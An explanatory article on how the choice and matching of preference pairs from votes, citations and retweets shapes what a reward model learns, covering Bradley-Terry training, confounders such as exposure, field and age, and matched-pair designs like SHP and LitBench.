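# How the choice of pairs shapes what a reward model learns: confounding, matching and sampling

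## What is a preference pair, and what does a reward model learn from it?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores items by how good they are, or picks the better of two. The items may be a chatbot's answers, forum posts or scientific papers. Developers train the model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two items and a label that records which one is better. A training set may hold a few thousand pairs or many millions. The training data doesn't define "better", so the model has to learn what it means from the labels.

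Most reward models are used to train another model. A language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself make its answers helpful or honest. A program can check a sum but not whether an explanation is clear. Lambert observes in *Lecture 8* of a course on the subject that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better long before they could write the better one. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater who could not say whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 may still pick confidently between two answers. Developers therefore collect comparisons, fit a reward model to them, and use its scores where they cannot afford a human judge.

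The training that follows is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model in training, or policy, writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. The algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started as, because a policy that drifts too far can settle on a narrow set of answers that exploit the reward model's errors. In GRPO, a common RLHF algorithm, the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer's score counts only relative to the group's average. Best-of-N sampling is a simpler method that skips this training. The model writes N answers, and the user gets the one with the highest score. With both methods, the reward model's errors affect the answers users get.

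### The Bradley-Terry model

To get scores out of labels, one needs an assumption about how scores produce labels. The usual one comes from a 1952 paper by the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Each item has a positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, shows the step from there to modern reward models. Write each strength as exp(r), where the reward r can be any number, and the formula becomes

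P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If A has a reward of 3 and B a reward of 2, the difference is 1, and σ(1) = 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73. The model therefore predicts that A wins about 73% of the time.

In practice the reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a next word. It scores both items of a pair, and the loss for that pair is

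loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Training adjusts the model to make the average loss as small as possible. Zhao describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. A few values show how it behaves:

| Reward of preferred item minus reward of rejected item | Predicted chance of the observed label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
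| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

The slope of the loss is one minus the predicted chance that the preferred response wins, so a pair the model already ranks correctly by 3 points pushes on the scores about a fifteenth as hard as a pair it ranks wrongly by 1 point.

If judges compare A and B many times and A wins three-quarters of the time, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a 75% chance that A wins, which requires a reward difference of log 3, or about 1.1. A reward difference therefore estimates how reliably one item beats another under whatever process produced the labels, and it tracks quality if that process does.

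### Only differences within a pair count

Adding 100 to both rewards in the example doesn't change the predicted probability, since 103 minus 102 is still 1. Zhao gives the general version, in which a constant that depends only on the prompt is added to any reward function. Both answers to a prompt receive the same constant, so the subtraction removes it and every predicted probability stays the same. The labels therefore contain no information about the constant, and the zero point of the reward scale is arbitrary for each prompt.

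If no training pair connects two groups of items, the groups' rewards have no common zero. This matters when ranking items from both groups together, but does no harm in GRPO or best-of-N sampling, where all the competing answers respond to one prompt.

The same cancellation is why the choice of pairs has so much influence. Whatever adds equally to both rewards drops out of the loss, so only differences between the two items can explain the label. Age, for example, can explain it if one item is old and the other new, but not if both date from the same week.

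However, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that a shared feature cancels only if it adds the same amount to both answers' rewards. In their example, the ideal summary is more concise than the ideal piece of creative writing. Two answers to one prompt share the type of task, but the task still affects which answer wins because it changes the value of conciseness.

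### Scalar reward models and generative judges

A scalar reward model gives each item its own number. A generative reward model, or generative judge, is a language model that reads the prompt and both items together and writes which item is better, often after some written reasoning. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct verdict. Unlike a scalar model, it can give circular verdicts, rating A above B, B above C and C above A.

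Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, trained one model of each type on the same preference data, starting from the same small language model. The generative judge was clearly better at ranking pairs on two benchmarks, but most of that advantage disappeared when the probability of its verdict was used as the reward in reinforcement learning. The researchers attribute this to the probability partly reflecting the judge's confidence. When the judge reasons in writing, the probabilities also often collapse, which makes them poor scores. The researchers instead had the judge compare the policy's answers with one another and used the number of wins as the reward. This raised the policy's result on AlpacaEval2, a chat benchmark, from 35.8% to 41.3%. Lambert's textbook still describes generative judges as behind scalar models on benchmarks. The newer comparison is fairer because it holds the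 training data fixed, but it used only one small base model.

The choice of pairs matters for both types, because both learn from the same labels. If the older item usually wins, either type can learn to favour old items.

### Where the pairs come from

The most direct way to get a preference pair is to ask an annotator which of two answers to the same prompt is better. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 2*, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. One answer explains how air scatters short wavelengths, while the other says vaguely that it is all physics. Some developers ask for a grade on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better", but most of them reduce the grade to a winner and a loser before training. A language model can replace the annotator, and for some tasks a few lines of code can supply the label, for example by checking whether an answer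 followed an instruction to use only lowercase letters.

One prompt can yield many pairs. For InstructGPT, an early chatbot model, OpenAI had annotators rank four to nine answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt are very similar, and the reward model overfitted when OpenAI shuffled them into the data as if they were independent, so OpenAI instead averaged the loss over all the pairs from each prompt.

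Preference pairs can also come from ratings, which are absolute scores given to each item on its own. *UltraFeedback* (Cui et al., 2023) is a widely used collection in which GPT-4 rated four answers to each of about 64,000 prompts for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes the usual way to convert these ratings into pairs. The answer with the highest overall score becomes the preferred item, and one of the other three, drawn at random, becomes the rejected one. Four answers allow six pairs, but this rule keeps only one and never compares the second-best answer with the third.

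Converting ratings to pairs also discards the score gap, the difference between the two items' absolute scores. A 5 against a 2 and a 5 against a 4 produce the same label. In training Llama 2, Meta restored the gap by requiring a larger reward difference where the gap was larger, but it dropped this requirement for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing returns. *ToolRM* (2025), which concerns models that operate software tools, uses the gap earlier, when selecting training pairs. It treats a large gap as a strong preference and a small one as a weak preference, and balances the pairs across these strengths.

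The third source is found feedback, meaning votes, citations, shares and decisions that people made without being asked for a comparison. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) took pairs of Reddit threads that differed only in the last comment and labelled the one with more upvotes as better. They also used Wikipedia edits that other editors had undone, labelling the restored text as better.

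Found feedback is attractive because it is plentiful. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, assembled about 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Each pair consisted of two answers to the same question with different net votes. They had first trained a separate model on 800,000 pairs from each of three forums. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, the StackExchange model scored 84.4, against 77.0 for Reddit and 69.0 for Quora. A model trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board reached 83.3, so votes on mathematics answers evidently carry some information about good answers in general.

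Votes also depend on exposure, meaning how many people had the chance to see, vote on or cite an item. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, which contains 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments, addresses this by including a pair only if the higher-scoring comment was not posted first.

### Confounders, strata and matched pairs

On a forum about home computers, one post is three years old and has 900 upvotes, and another went up yesterday and has 12. A rule that compares raw upvote counts labels the old post as better. It may be better, but it has also had three years of readers, and its text mentions software versions that nobody uses any more. A reward model can lower its loss on pairs like this by giving higher scores to posts that sound old.

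Age is a confounder here, meaning something other than quality that affects the label and can be at least partly inferred from the item. If the text held no trace of its age, the extra votes would add noise to the labels, but the model could not learn to score items by age.

The old post could instead be paired with another on the same topic from the same week, which has 300 upvotes. These two posts are a matched pair, meaning that they are alike on chosen attributes. The gap is still large, at 600 upvotes, but neither topic nor date can explain it. All the posts on that topic from that week form a stratum, a group within which the dataset's builder allows pairs. Two answers to the same prompt are also a matched pair, and all the answers to that prompt form the stratum. Matched pairs can still differ in attributes that weren't chosen for matching, such as length or the author's fame.

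Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use "confounding" more narrowly, for differences in who does the judging. Medical experts tend to ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. Other people ask other questions and may prefer plain language. A reward model trained without information about who was judging can wrongly generalize the experts' preference to everyone. The paper treats features that occur together in the text as a separate problem of overlap (also called positivity). The effects of these features can be told apart only if all the relevant combinations occur in the data. If every post about old software is also long, training on those posts can't separate the effect of age from that of length.

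### Two decisions

Anyone who builds preference pairs from a collection of items first has to decide which items may be paired. They might allow any two items, or only two from the same stratum. Ten thousand posts allow about 50 million pairs. If the posts are divided into a hundred strata of a hundred posts each, and only posts in the same stratum may be paired, about 495,000 pairs remain, or about 1%.

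There are often still more permitted pairs than anyone wants to train on, so one must also decide which to sample. One can draw them at random, favour large score gaps, or limit how often any one item appears. This choice can change what the model learns. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training minimises the mismatch between the model's predicted preferences and those in the data, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs. If the model can represent a set of scores that reproduces all the preferences exactly, the weights do not change the ideal solution for the pairs that occur. Otherwise, the model has to get some pairs wrong, and the sampling determines which errors are penalised most.

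## Why does pairing items by raw score mislead a reward model?

The simplest way to build pairs from found feedback is to take any two items and label the one with the higher raw score as better. But a vote or citation count combines several influences, and the label doesn't show which of them caused the difference in scores.

### What a score is made of

Suppose 10,000 people read one forum answer and 3% of them upvote it, while 1,000 people read another and 12% upvote that. The first answer ends up with 300 votes and the second with 120, although readers of the second were four times as likely to approve. A vote count is roughly the number of readers multiplied by the share who vote. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum and doesn't change which item scores higher, so one can write

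score = quality + exposure + topic effect

Quality is whatever the developer wants the reward model to measure. Exposure is the part of the score that comes from how many people saw the item. The topic effect is the part that comes from an audience's habits, such as how many references a typical paper in a field lists. Topic can also affect the score through exposure. On Reddit, for example, busier forums produce more high-scoring comments, according to Stanford.

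In a pair, each term becomes a difference. Item A gets the "better" label if

(quality of A − quality of B) + (exposure of A − exposure of B) + (topic effect of A − topic effect of B) > 0

The reward model gets only the text and none of these terms directly. Quality and topic both shape the text. Exposure usually doesn't, but exposure and the text often have a common cause. One such cause is date, as with the old forum post that mentioned outdated software. Another is an author's fame, which brings in readers and may come with a recognisable style. Old vocabulary can therefore predict which item in a pair has the higher score, even if it had no effect on the votes.

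### Noise and confounding

Exposure that is unrelated to the text only adds noise. A post may do well because it happened to go up when many people were online. Some worse posts then beat better ones, but good and bad posts are equally likely to get this luck, so the post with the better text still wins more than half the time. The wrong labels pull the model's predictions towards 50% and shrink the differences between rewards, but they don't change the order. With enough pairs, the model can still learn to rank by quality.

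Exposure is a confounder when the text reveals it. Collecting more data doesn't fix this, because old vocabulary predicts the label in every new batch of pairs too. Testing on held-out pairs labeled by the same rule doesn't reveal the problem either.

Poor overlap is a different problem, which more data can sometimes solve. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that separating two features that nearly always occur together takes a great many examples. If one of the features has no effect on the label, the reward model will eventually learn this from the rare pairs in which only that feature differs. But exposure does affect the label, so the model would only learn from such pairs that exposure matters.

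A score can also mislead a reward model when the unwanted part of the score is unrelated to quality. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models a field-adjusted citation score as scientific value plus an error that is independent of value and averages zero. Such an error could still depend on the author's fame, and a reward model could learn to recognise famous authors from their style.

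### A worked example

When two posts are on the same topic, the topic effect cancels. Suppose the quality difference within such a pair is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the exposure difference is independent of it and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The score difference is the sum of the two, so its standard deviation is √(1² + 2²) ≈ 2.24. Its correlation is 1/2.24 ≈ 0.45 with the quality difference and 2/2.24 ≈ 0.89 with the exposure difference.

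For two normal variables with mean 0 and correlation ρ, the chance that they have the same sign is

P(same sign) = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

with the arcsine in radians. The label therefore agrees with quality in about 65% of pairs and with exposure in about 85%. If the dataset's builder now matches posts on date, and this cuts the standard deviation of the exposure difference to 0.5, the two figures trade places:

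| Standard deviation of the exposure difference | Label agrees with quality | Label agrees with exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (random pairs) | 65% | 85% |
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 (matched pairs) | 85% | 65% |

What a reward model learns from the random pairs depends on how much the text reveals about exposure. Suppose a model has unlimited data and can judge quality perfectly from the text. If the text contains no information about exposure, the model ranks posts by quality alone. It picks the better post every time, although it matches only 65% of the labels. If the text reveals exposure completely, the model ranks posts by quality plus exposure. It is then a worse reward model, because it picks the better post only 65% of the time, but it has higher test accuracy because it matches every label.

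In most real cases, the text predicts only part of the difference in exposure between two posts. If it predicts half the variance of that difference, the model matches about 78% of the labels and picks the better post about 70% of the time.

The standard deviations here are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones directly because quality is not observable. Exposure and quality are also rarely independent, since many sites show popular posts to more people, so separating the two takes an experiment.

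### Votes follow earlier votes

Voters can usually see how others have voted. Ordinary data can't show how much this sways them, because a comment with many early votes may simply be good. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social influence bias*, therefore assigned the first vote at random. Over five months, on a news site similar to Reddit, they gave 4,049 comments an artificial upvote and 1,942 an artificial downvote, and kept the rest of the 101,281 comments as controls. The groups were equally good on average, so any later difference between them came from the first vote.

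The next person to see a comment was 32% more likely to upvote it if it had been given an artificial upvote. MIT News reported that these comments ended up with ratings 25% higher on average and were 30% more likely to reach a very high rating. An artificial downvote also attracted more downvotes, but other readers cancelled these out with extra upvotes. The herding after an upvote appeared in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, fun or general news.

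A random vote is unrelated to an item's text, so it would only add noise to a reward model's training data. Herding, where later voters follow earlier ones, does more damage when the early votes depend on something the model can detect in the text. If an author's fans vote first, later voters enlarge the lead, and the model can learn to reward the author's style. Pairing items from different topics distorts the comparison further, because the same early lead would grow in a politics thread but not in an IT thread.

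The size of the effect, and even its direction, varies between studies. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) reports two further experiments with random votes. An upvote raised the final score of posts by 11% on average but had no such effect on comments. A downvote lowered the score of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%, so readers in these experiments did not offset the downvotes. One arbitrary vote can change a final score, but a correction estimated on one site may be wrong for another.

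Rules that compare Reddit comments by timestamp account for unequal exposure but not for herding, in which voters are influenced by the scores they see. Stanford warns that the labels in its own dataset might have been different if voters had not seen the scores.

Herding can also rearrange a whole ranking. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, set up a music website where 14,341 participants across two experiments could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. In each experiment, they randomly assigned about 1,400 people to an independent group that saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others joined one of eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they could also see how often members of their world had downloaded each song. All download counts started at zero.

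Downloads in the independent group measured the songs' quality, and the eight worlds showed how much the same songs' success could vary among similar listeners. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in every world than in the independent group. A song's share of downloads also differed more between worlds than between random halves of the independent group. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment, which listed the songs by popularity instead of arranging them at random. Salganik and colleagues concluded that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but any other result was possible.

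Votes from a real site are like the downloads from just one of these worlds. If the site's history were rerun, many pairs would get the opposite label, particularly pairs of middling items, whose ranks were the least predictable in the experiment. Keeping only pairs with a large score gap only partly fixes this, because social influence also widens the gaps.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the popularity ranking and showed people the false counts. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time. But the very best songs eventually recovered, so votes retained some information about quality.

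### Citations depend on field and age

For citations, the topic and age effects are easy to measure. FECYT (2026), the Spanish science foundation, publishes worldwide averages from the Scopus database. The table gives the average number of citations per article or review up to May 20, 2026, for four fields:

| Field | Published 2014 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra and number theory | 9.6 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
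| Artificial intelligence | 39.7 | 36.0 | 23.8 | 11.8 |
| Cell biology | 55.6 | 34.9 | 21.8 | 9.7 |
| Colloid and surface chemistry | 84.5 | 55.1 | 34.4 | 17.7 |

Among papers from 2014, the average citation count in colloid and surface chemistry is almost nine times that in algebra. The average AI paper from 2024 already has more citations than the average algebra paper from 2013, which has 10.6. The effect of age also varies by field. Between the 2014 and 2020 papers, the average falls by 37% in cell biology but by only 9% in AI. A single age correction for all fields would therefore be wrong, and matching has to use field and year together. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) matches citation pairs this way to reduce both field and age biases.

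A few highly cited papers can greatly raise a field's average, so averages alone don't show how often field would decide which paper in a pair has more citations. *Universality of citation distributions* (Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano, 2008) compared the full distributions. Papers from 1999 averaged 38.7 citations in developmental biology and 5.7 in aerospace engineering, and papers with 100 citations were about 50 times as common in developmental biology. Within each field, citation counts roughly followed a lognormal curve (their logarithms were normally distributed) with the same spread. These curves imply that a random developmental biology paper has more citations than a random aerospace engineering paper about 88% of the time. A reward model trained on such pairs could predict most of them correctly from field alone.

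Narrower collections have the same problem. In *Rescaling citations of publications in Physics*, Radicchi and Castellano (2010) found large differences in citations between fields and years within the *Physical Review* journals.

When recent papers are paired with older ones, age can decide most comparisons by citation count. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) counted citations in May 2026 for every paper from a Brazilian AI conference. Of the 147 papers from 2025, 128 had no citations, compared with 41 of the 116 from 2024 and about 12% of papers at least three years old. If we randomly pair 2025 papers with papers at least three years old, only the older paper has citations in about 77% of pairs. In another 10%, neither has any, so there is no winner. The study attributes the zeros to the short time since publication, not to low quality.

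Whether the topic effect is a confounder depends on what the reward model is for. Radicchi and colleagues point out that an aerospace paper with 20 citations ranks higher relative to its field's average than a developmental biology paper with 100. But they caution that the aerospace paper isn't necessarily more important, since a paper can stand out in a very narrow field and matter little to science as a whole. A developer who wants a model to choose between fields might want to keep some of the topic effect. Raw citation counts are still a poor guide to how much to keep, because they also reflect how many references each field's papers usually list.

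A model can learn a paper's field from its text. Li and Jacobson (2026) rely on this in *MIRAI*, which predicts a paper's citations over five years from its title, abstract and publication date. They chose not to adjust the citation counts for field and left the model to infer it from the text. For papers from 2021, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the actual counts. Recognising a highly cited field helps to forecast citations, but it would be a fault in a reward model meant to measure quality. The correlation does not show how much of the model's performance comes from recognising fields rather than good papers.

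*ReviewGuard* (Rasool, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough indication of how much such effects can matter. The researchers trained a language model to rate AI papers, rewarding it more the closer its rating came to one-fifth of the paper's citation count, capped at ten. They used the same scale for papers of every age, and they acknowledge that the reward may partly reflect popularity. They tested the model on the 1,000 most-cited papers among those that conferences had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with raw citation counts and 0.729 with counts adjusted for field and year. The drop is small, but all these papers are about AI and machine learning, and a model could exploit much larger field differences in a collection that mixed algebra with cell biology.

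## How are votes and shares turned into pairs matched on topic, author and date?

Matching pairs on topic, author and date cancels most of the effects of all three, so researchers don't have to measure those effects. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers developed several ways to find such pairs on Twitter and Reddit. Their models are now outdated, but current datasets still use similar pairing rules.

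### Two tweets by one author with the same link

News outlets and shops often tweet the same link twice in different words. For *The effect of wording on message propagation* (2014), Tan, Lee and Pang collected 1.77 million such pairs to test whether wording affects how often people share a message. The tweet with more retweets counts as the better one. Both tweets come from the same author, and the shared link keeps the topic the same. Twitter showed tweets in chronological order at the time, so no ranking algorithm favoured either tweet.

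The tweets in each pair still went out at different times, so followers might, for example, skip the later one as old news. Tan and colleagues measured this effect with another 632,000 pairs, in which an author had posted the same text twice, apart from spacing. Because the wording was the same, any difference in retweets must come from timing, audience or luck.

Let n₁ be the number of retweets of the earlier tweet and n₂ that of the later one. The researchers grouped the identical pairs by n₁, took the average of n₂ in each group, and added up the deviations:

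D = Σ |average of n₂ − n₁|, summed over n₁ = 0, 1, ..., 9

A small D means that the later copy did about as well as the earlier one. D was low when the tweets were at most 12 hours apart and the author had more than 5,000 followers. Stricter limits would have left less data. The retweet counts of identical tweets had a correlation of 0.853 within these limits and 0.305 outside them, where the earlier copy tended to get more retweets.

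This check is the strongest part of the study because it tests the matching directly. However, D covers only pairs whose earlier tweet had fewer than ten retweets, since higher counts were too rare to average. The final dataset contains only pairs that differ by at least ten retweets.

After applying the two limits to the 1.77 million pairs, the researchers dropped the half with the most similar wording and took at most 50 pairs from any author. Of the rest, they kept the 5% in which the later tweet led by the most retweets and the 5% in which it trailed by the most. This left 11,404 pairs, or 0.6% of the original collection. The later tweet has more retweets in half of them, so posting order alone can't predict the label. The cut-offs were at least 10 more retweets than the earlier tweet for the first group and at least 15 fewer for the second. This difference suggests that earlier tweets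 kept a small advantage even within the limits.

People found it hard to pick the winner from the wording alone. In a test with 100 of the pairs, 106 people were right 61.3% of the time on average. The majority answer was right for 73% of the pairs, so the wording carries information that a single reader often misses. In an earlier study that didn't control for topic and author, accuracy was between 73.8% and 81.2%, but only two people took part.

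Tan and colleagues then trained a logistic regression on the differences between the two tweets' features, such as their words, length and similarity to newspaper headlines. This amounts to a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of the features. For comparison, they trained a classifier on the 10,000 most and 10,000 least retweeted tweets in an uncontrolled collection. This classifier also received the author's follower count and the time of posting.

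| Training data | Accuracy on uncontrolled tweets | Accuracy on matched pairs (cross-validation) | Accuracy on matched pairs (held-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncontrolled tweets | 98.8% | 55.9% | 55.3% |
| Matched pairs | – | 66.5% | 65.6% |

The uncontrolled classifier was almost perfect on its own kind of data but barely better than chance on matched pairs. Retraining it without the follower count did not help. The words it favoured most included "teen", "fans", "bieber" and "houston", which mainly identify topics and audiences. The classifier trained on matched pairs favoured words such as "retweet", "breaking", "official" and "please".

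Matched pairs are harder to judge than extremes of popularity, which explains some of the drop. The added difficulty can't explain all of it, because a classifier that learned only single words from the matched pairs also beat the uncontrolled one on the same test.

Matching removes confounders, but it doesn't make retweets a measure of quality. Asking for retweets, for example with the word "please", brings more of them whoever asks and whatever the topic, so a reward model trained on these pairs would learn to reward such requests.

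### Posts and replies made close together

*Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (Hessel, Lee and Mimno, 2017) paired captioned images posted to the same subreddit (a Reddit forum on one subject) at close to the same time. The higher-scoring post in each pair had to lead by at least 20 points and have at least twice the other's score. In the two busiest forums, the posts in a pair were at most 30 seconds apart.

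Such short gaps matter because average scores change quickly. On aww, a forum for cute animals, posts made at 6 a.m. had an average score of about 64, and those made at 7 a.m. about 93. Pairing also avoids the need to divide each score by the average for the surrounding hour, which would be crude when scores change this fast and would let one very popular post lower the adjusted scores of all its neighbours.

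The table compares three ways of predicting the winner. The first picks the earlier post, the second uses only the author's history in the forum, and the third uses only the image and caption.

| Subreddit | Longest gap allowed | Earlier post | Author's history | Image and caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aww | 30 seconds | 51.7% | 56.3% | 67.1% |
| pics | 30 seconds | 51.1% | 55.3% | 62.7% |
| cats | 15 minutes | 49.9% | 54.6% | 65.9% |
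| MakeupAddiction | 1 hour | 48.9% | 60.9% | 67.7% |
| FoodPorn | 2 hours | 48.6% | 56.0% | 65.8% |
| RedditLaqueristas (nail art) | 30 minutes | 48.7% | 68.4% | 66.4% |

Picking the earlier post was right for about half the pairs in every forum. A neural network given only the posting times did no better, so the matching had removed time as a useful clue.

The author remained a possible confounder. In the nail-art forum, an author's history predicted the winner better than the image and caption did. But pairing posts by the same author would have excluded at least 75% of the posts on pics, whose authors had posted only once or had deleted their accounts. It might also have removed something worth learning, because an author whose earlier photos did well may take better photos. Such an author may instead have loyal fans, and Hessel and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. The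 Twitter design removes the effects of both loyal fans and differences in skill between authors.

Matching pairs on date doesn't ensure that a model stays accurate outside its training period. The accuracy of the image-and-caption model for MakeupAddiction fell from 67.7% to 62.7% on pairs from outside that period. The researchers found some signs that the community had changed.

In *Dialogue Response Ranking Training with Large-Scale Human Feedback Data*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used a similar design to choose better replies for chatbots. They paired two replies to the same Reddit comment, posted at most an hour apart, and required a minimum gap in feedback. A reply with more downvotes than upvotes could only be the losing reply in a pair. They trained their models, DialogRPT, on 133 million pairs, some of which contrasted human replies with random or machine-written ones.

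On new pairs of human replies, DialogRPT picked the one with more net votes 68.3% of the time, compared with 53.1% for a rule based only on length. When the task was to predict which reply would receive more direct responses, DialogRPT was right 75.2% of the time and the length rule 59.5%. The choice of feedback therefore affects how much a model can gain from a superficial feature.

Early replies tend to collect more feedback, and a gap of up to an hour can still give the earlier reply an advantage. Gao and colleagues acknowledged that differences in visibility and social influence might still affect their pairs. They therefore asked people to compare 1,000 pairs of machine-written replies, which had no votes. A combination of the feedback models agreed with these people only 62.9% of the time. Adding a model that scored how human a reply seemed raised this to 79.2%. The feedback models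 had evidently learned too little from pairs of human replies about the faults of machine-written ones.

### The later comment has to win

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset, known as SHP, doesn't try to make exposure equal. Within one Reddit post, Stanford keeps a pair only if the comment with the higher score came later. (One line of the documentation gives the opposite order, but the introduction and the description of the time field both fit this version.)

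Two comments on the same post share a topic effect, which leaves only quality and exposure to explain the score gap. If the later comment has the higher score, then

quality of later − quality of earlier > exposure of earlier − exposure of later

The earlier comment has had more time to collect votes, so the right-hand side is normally positive. The later comment must then be better, since it won despite this disadvantage. The size of the disadvantage doesn't matter, so the rule needs no 30-second or 12-hour limit.

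The argument fails if the later comment had more readers. This can happen because sites use votes to decide which comments to highlight, as Gao and colleagues note. A late comment that gets a few lucky votes may then be seen by more readers than an earlier one.

Kawin Ethayarajh, one of the dataset's creators, explained the origin of the rule in *Any Discussion in the original paper*, a thread on the dataset's web page. The team had first labelled the comment with the higher score as better, regardless of which was posted first. They then measured the usable information in these pairs, meaning how much a given kind of model can learn about the labels from the text, and found that it was zero. In all the pairs that were easiest to learn, the higher-scoring comment had been posted later, so the team kept only such pairs. This made the usable information comparable to that of Anthropic's helpfulness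 data, in which people chose between a chatbot's answers.

Labels can become easier to predict without becoming more accurate. Under the rule, the later comment is always the preferred one, so any sign in the text that a comment came later would also make the labels easier to predict. The result for the unfiltered pairs is somewhat reassuring. Earlier comments tend to score higher, so a model that could tell from the text which comment came first should have predicted some of those labels. The models in this test, T5 and a version of GPT-3, evidently could not tell, though newer models may be better at it.

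SHP covers 18 subreddits, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. A FLAN-T5-xl model trained on all of them predicts the winner 72–73% of the time overall and 65–80% of the time on individual forums. Stanford warns that a model trained on one forum will do poorly on an unrelated one, so even with well-matched pairs, what a model learns about good answers is partly specific to that forum. Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, a larger version with one to ten million pairs, adds data from StackExchange.

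### What the timestamp rule costs

A simple model shows how much the rule discards. Suppose the quality difference between two comments is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the earlier comment's head start is always worth 1 on the same scale, and nothing else affects the scores.

| Which comment is better? | Which has the higher score? | Share of pairs | What the rule does |
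|---|---|---|---|
| Later, by more than 1 | Later | 16% | Keeps the pair |
| Later, by less than 1 | Earlier | 34% | Drops the pair |
| Earlier | Earlier | 50% | Drops the pair |

The rule keeps 16% of the pairs, and all their labels are correct. Labelling every pair by raw score would make only 66% of the labels correct. On a site with millions of comments, discarding 84% of the pairs to get correct labels can be worthwhile.

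This method drops every pair in which the earlier comment is better, so the data loses evidence that an early comment can be good. The first comment on a post can only appear as the loser to a later one.

This can do harm because early and late comments may read differently. The first person to answer a question may give the obvious answer, and later commenters may add details, correct it or make a joke. A phrase such as "to add to the other answers" shows that a comment came late. If only one comment in a pair contains it, that comment is probably the later one and therefore the winner. A reward model could learn to score such phrases highly, although they make no sense in a chatbot's answer.

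*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a study of how similar stories are, pairs human stories from Reddit only if they were posted within 15 minutes of each other, because writers can read earlier entries and might change their own stories in response. With further limits on length and votes, only 44 story prompts remained.

A test set built with the timestamp rule can't reveal whether a model favours later comments. Always picking the later comment would score 100% on SHP, but only about 50% on the pairs from Hessel and colleagues. FLAN-T5-xl's accuracy of 72–73% shows that it doesn't recognise lateness perfectly, but doesn't show how much its partial recognition of lateness contributes to that score. A builder with enough data could instead pair comments made minutes apart and balance the set so that the earlier one wins half the time. The labels would be somewhat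 noisier, because the earlier comment would still have a small head start, but lateness would no longer predict them.

### LitBench adds a control for length

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) applies the timestamp rule to fiction. Its stories come from r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where one user posts an idea and others reply with stories. In each pair, the story with more upvotes must also be the later one. Each story has at least 10 upvotes, and the upvote difference within a pair is at least 25%. The dataset has 43,827 training pairs with stories from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs with newer ones.

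After these steps, the longer story won in 65.25% of pairs, so a reward model could have done fairly well by counting words. Readers may prefer longer stories, but the timestamp rule may also have contributed. A long story takes more time to write, so it tends to appear later, and only the later story in a pair can win.

Fein and colleagues therefore sorted the pairs into 100 groups by length difference and removed pairs until the distribution was symmetrical. For a given difference in length, the longer story now wins about as often as the shorter one. The dataset still contains stories of many lengths, which it would not if they had paired only stories of equal length.

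The best reward models, a Bradley-Terry model and a generative judge that gave its verdict without written reasoning, both reached 78% accuracy on the test pairs. With written reasoning, the generative judge reached only 72%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general-purpose model tested without further training, reached 73%. These were 2025 models, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's judges.

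To test the controls, the researchers trained a small Bradley-Terry model on two less filtered datasets. The first ignored posting times, and accuracy levelled off at 65% even though the dataset had 395,000 pairs, nine times as many as LitBench. The second had 1.03 million pairs and used the timestamp rule but did not control for length. Accuracy levelled off at 70%, and the model usually chose the longer story.

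The results suggest that better pairs can improve a reward model more than a larger number of pairs. But the test favours the full set of controls, because the test pairs went through the same filters as LitBench's training pairs. A model that has learned to prefer early stories will rightly score lower on it, but one that has learned to prefer late stories will score higher. The two less filtered datasets also differ in more than the timestamp rule. Only the dataset without the rule excluded stories with fewer than 10 upvotes, so the difference between 65% and 70% doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

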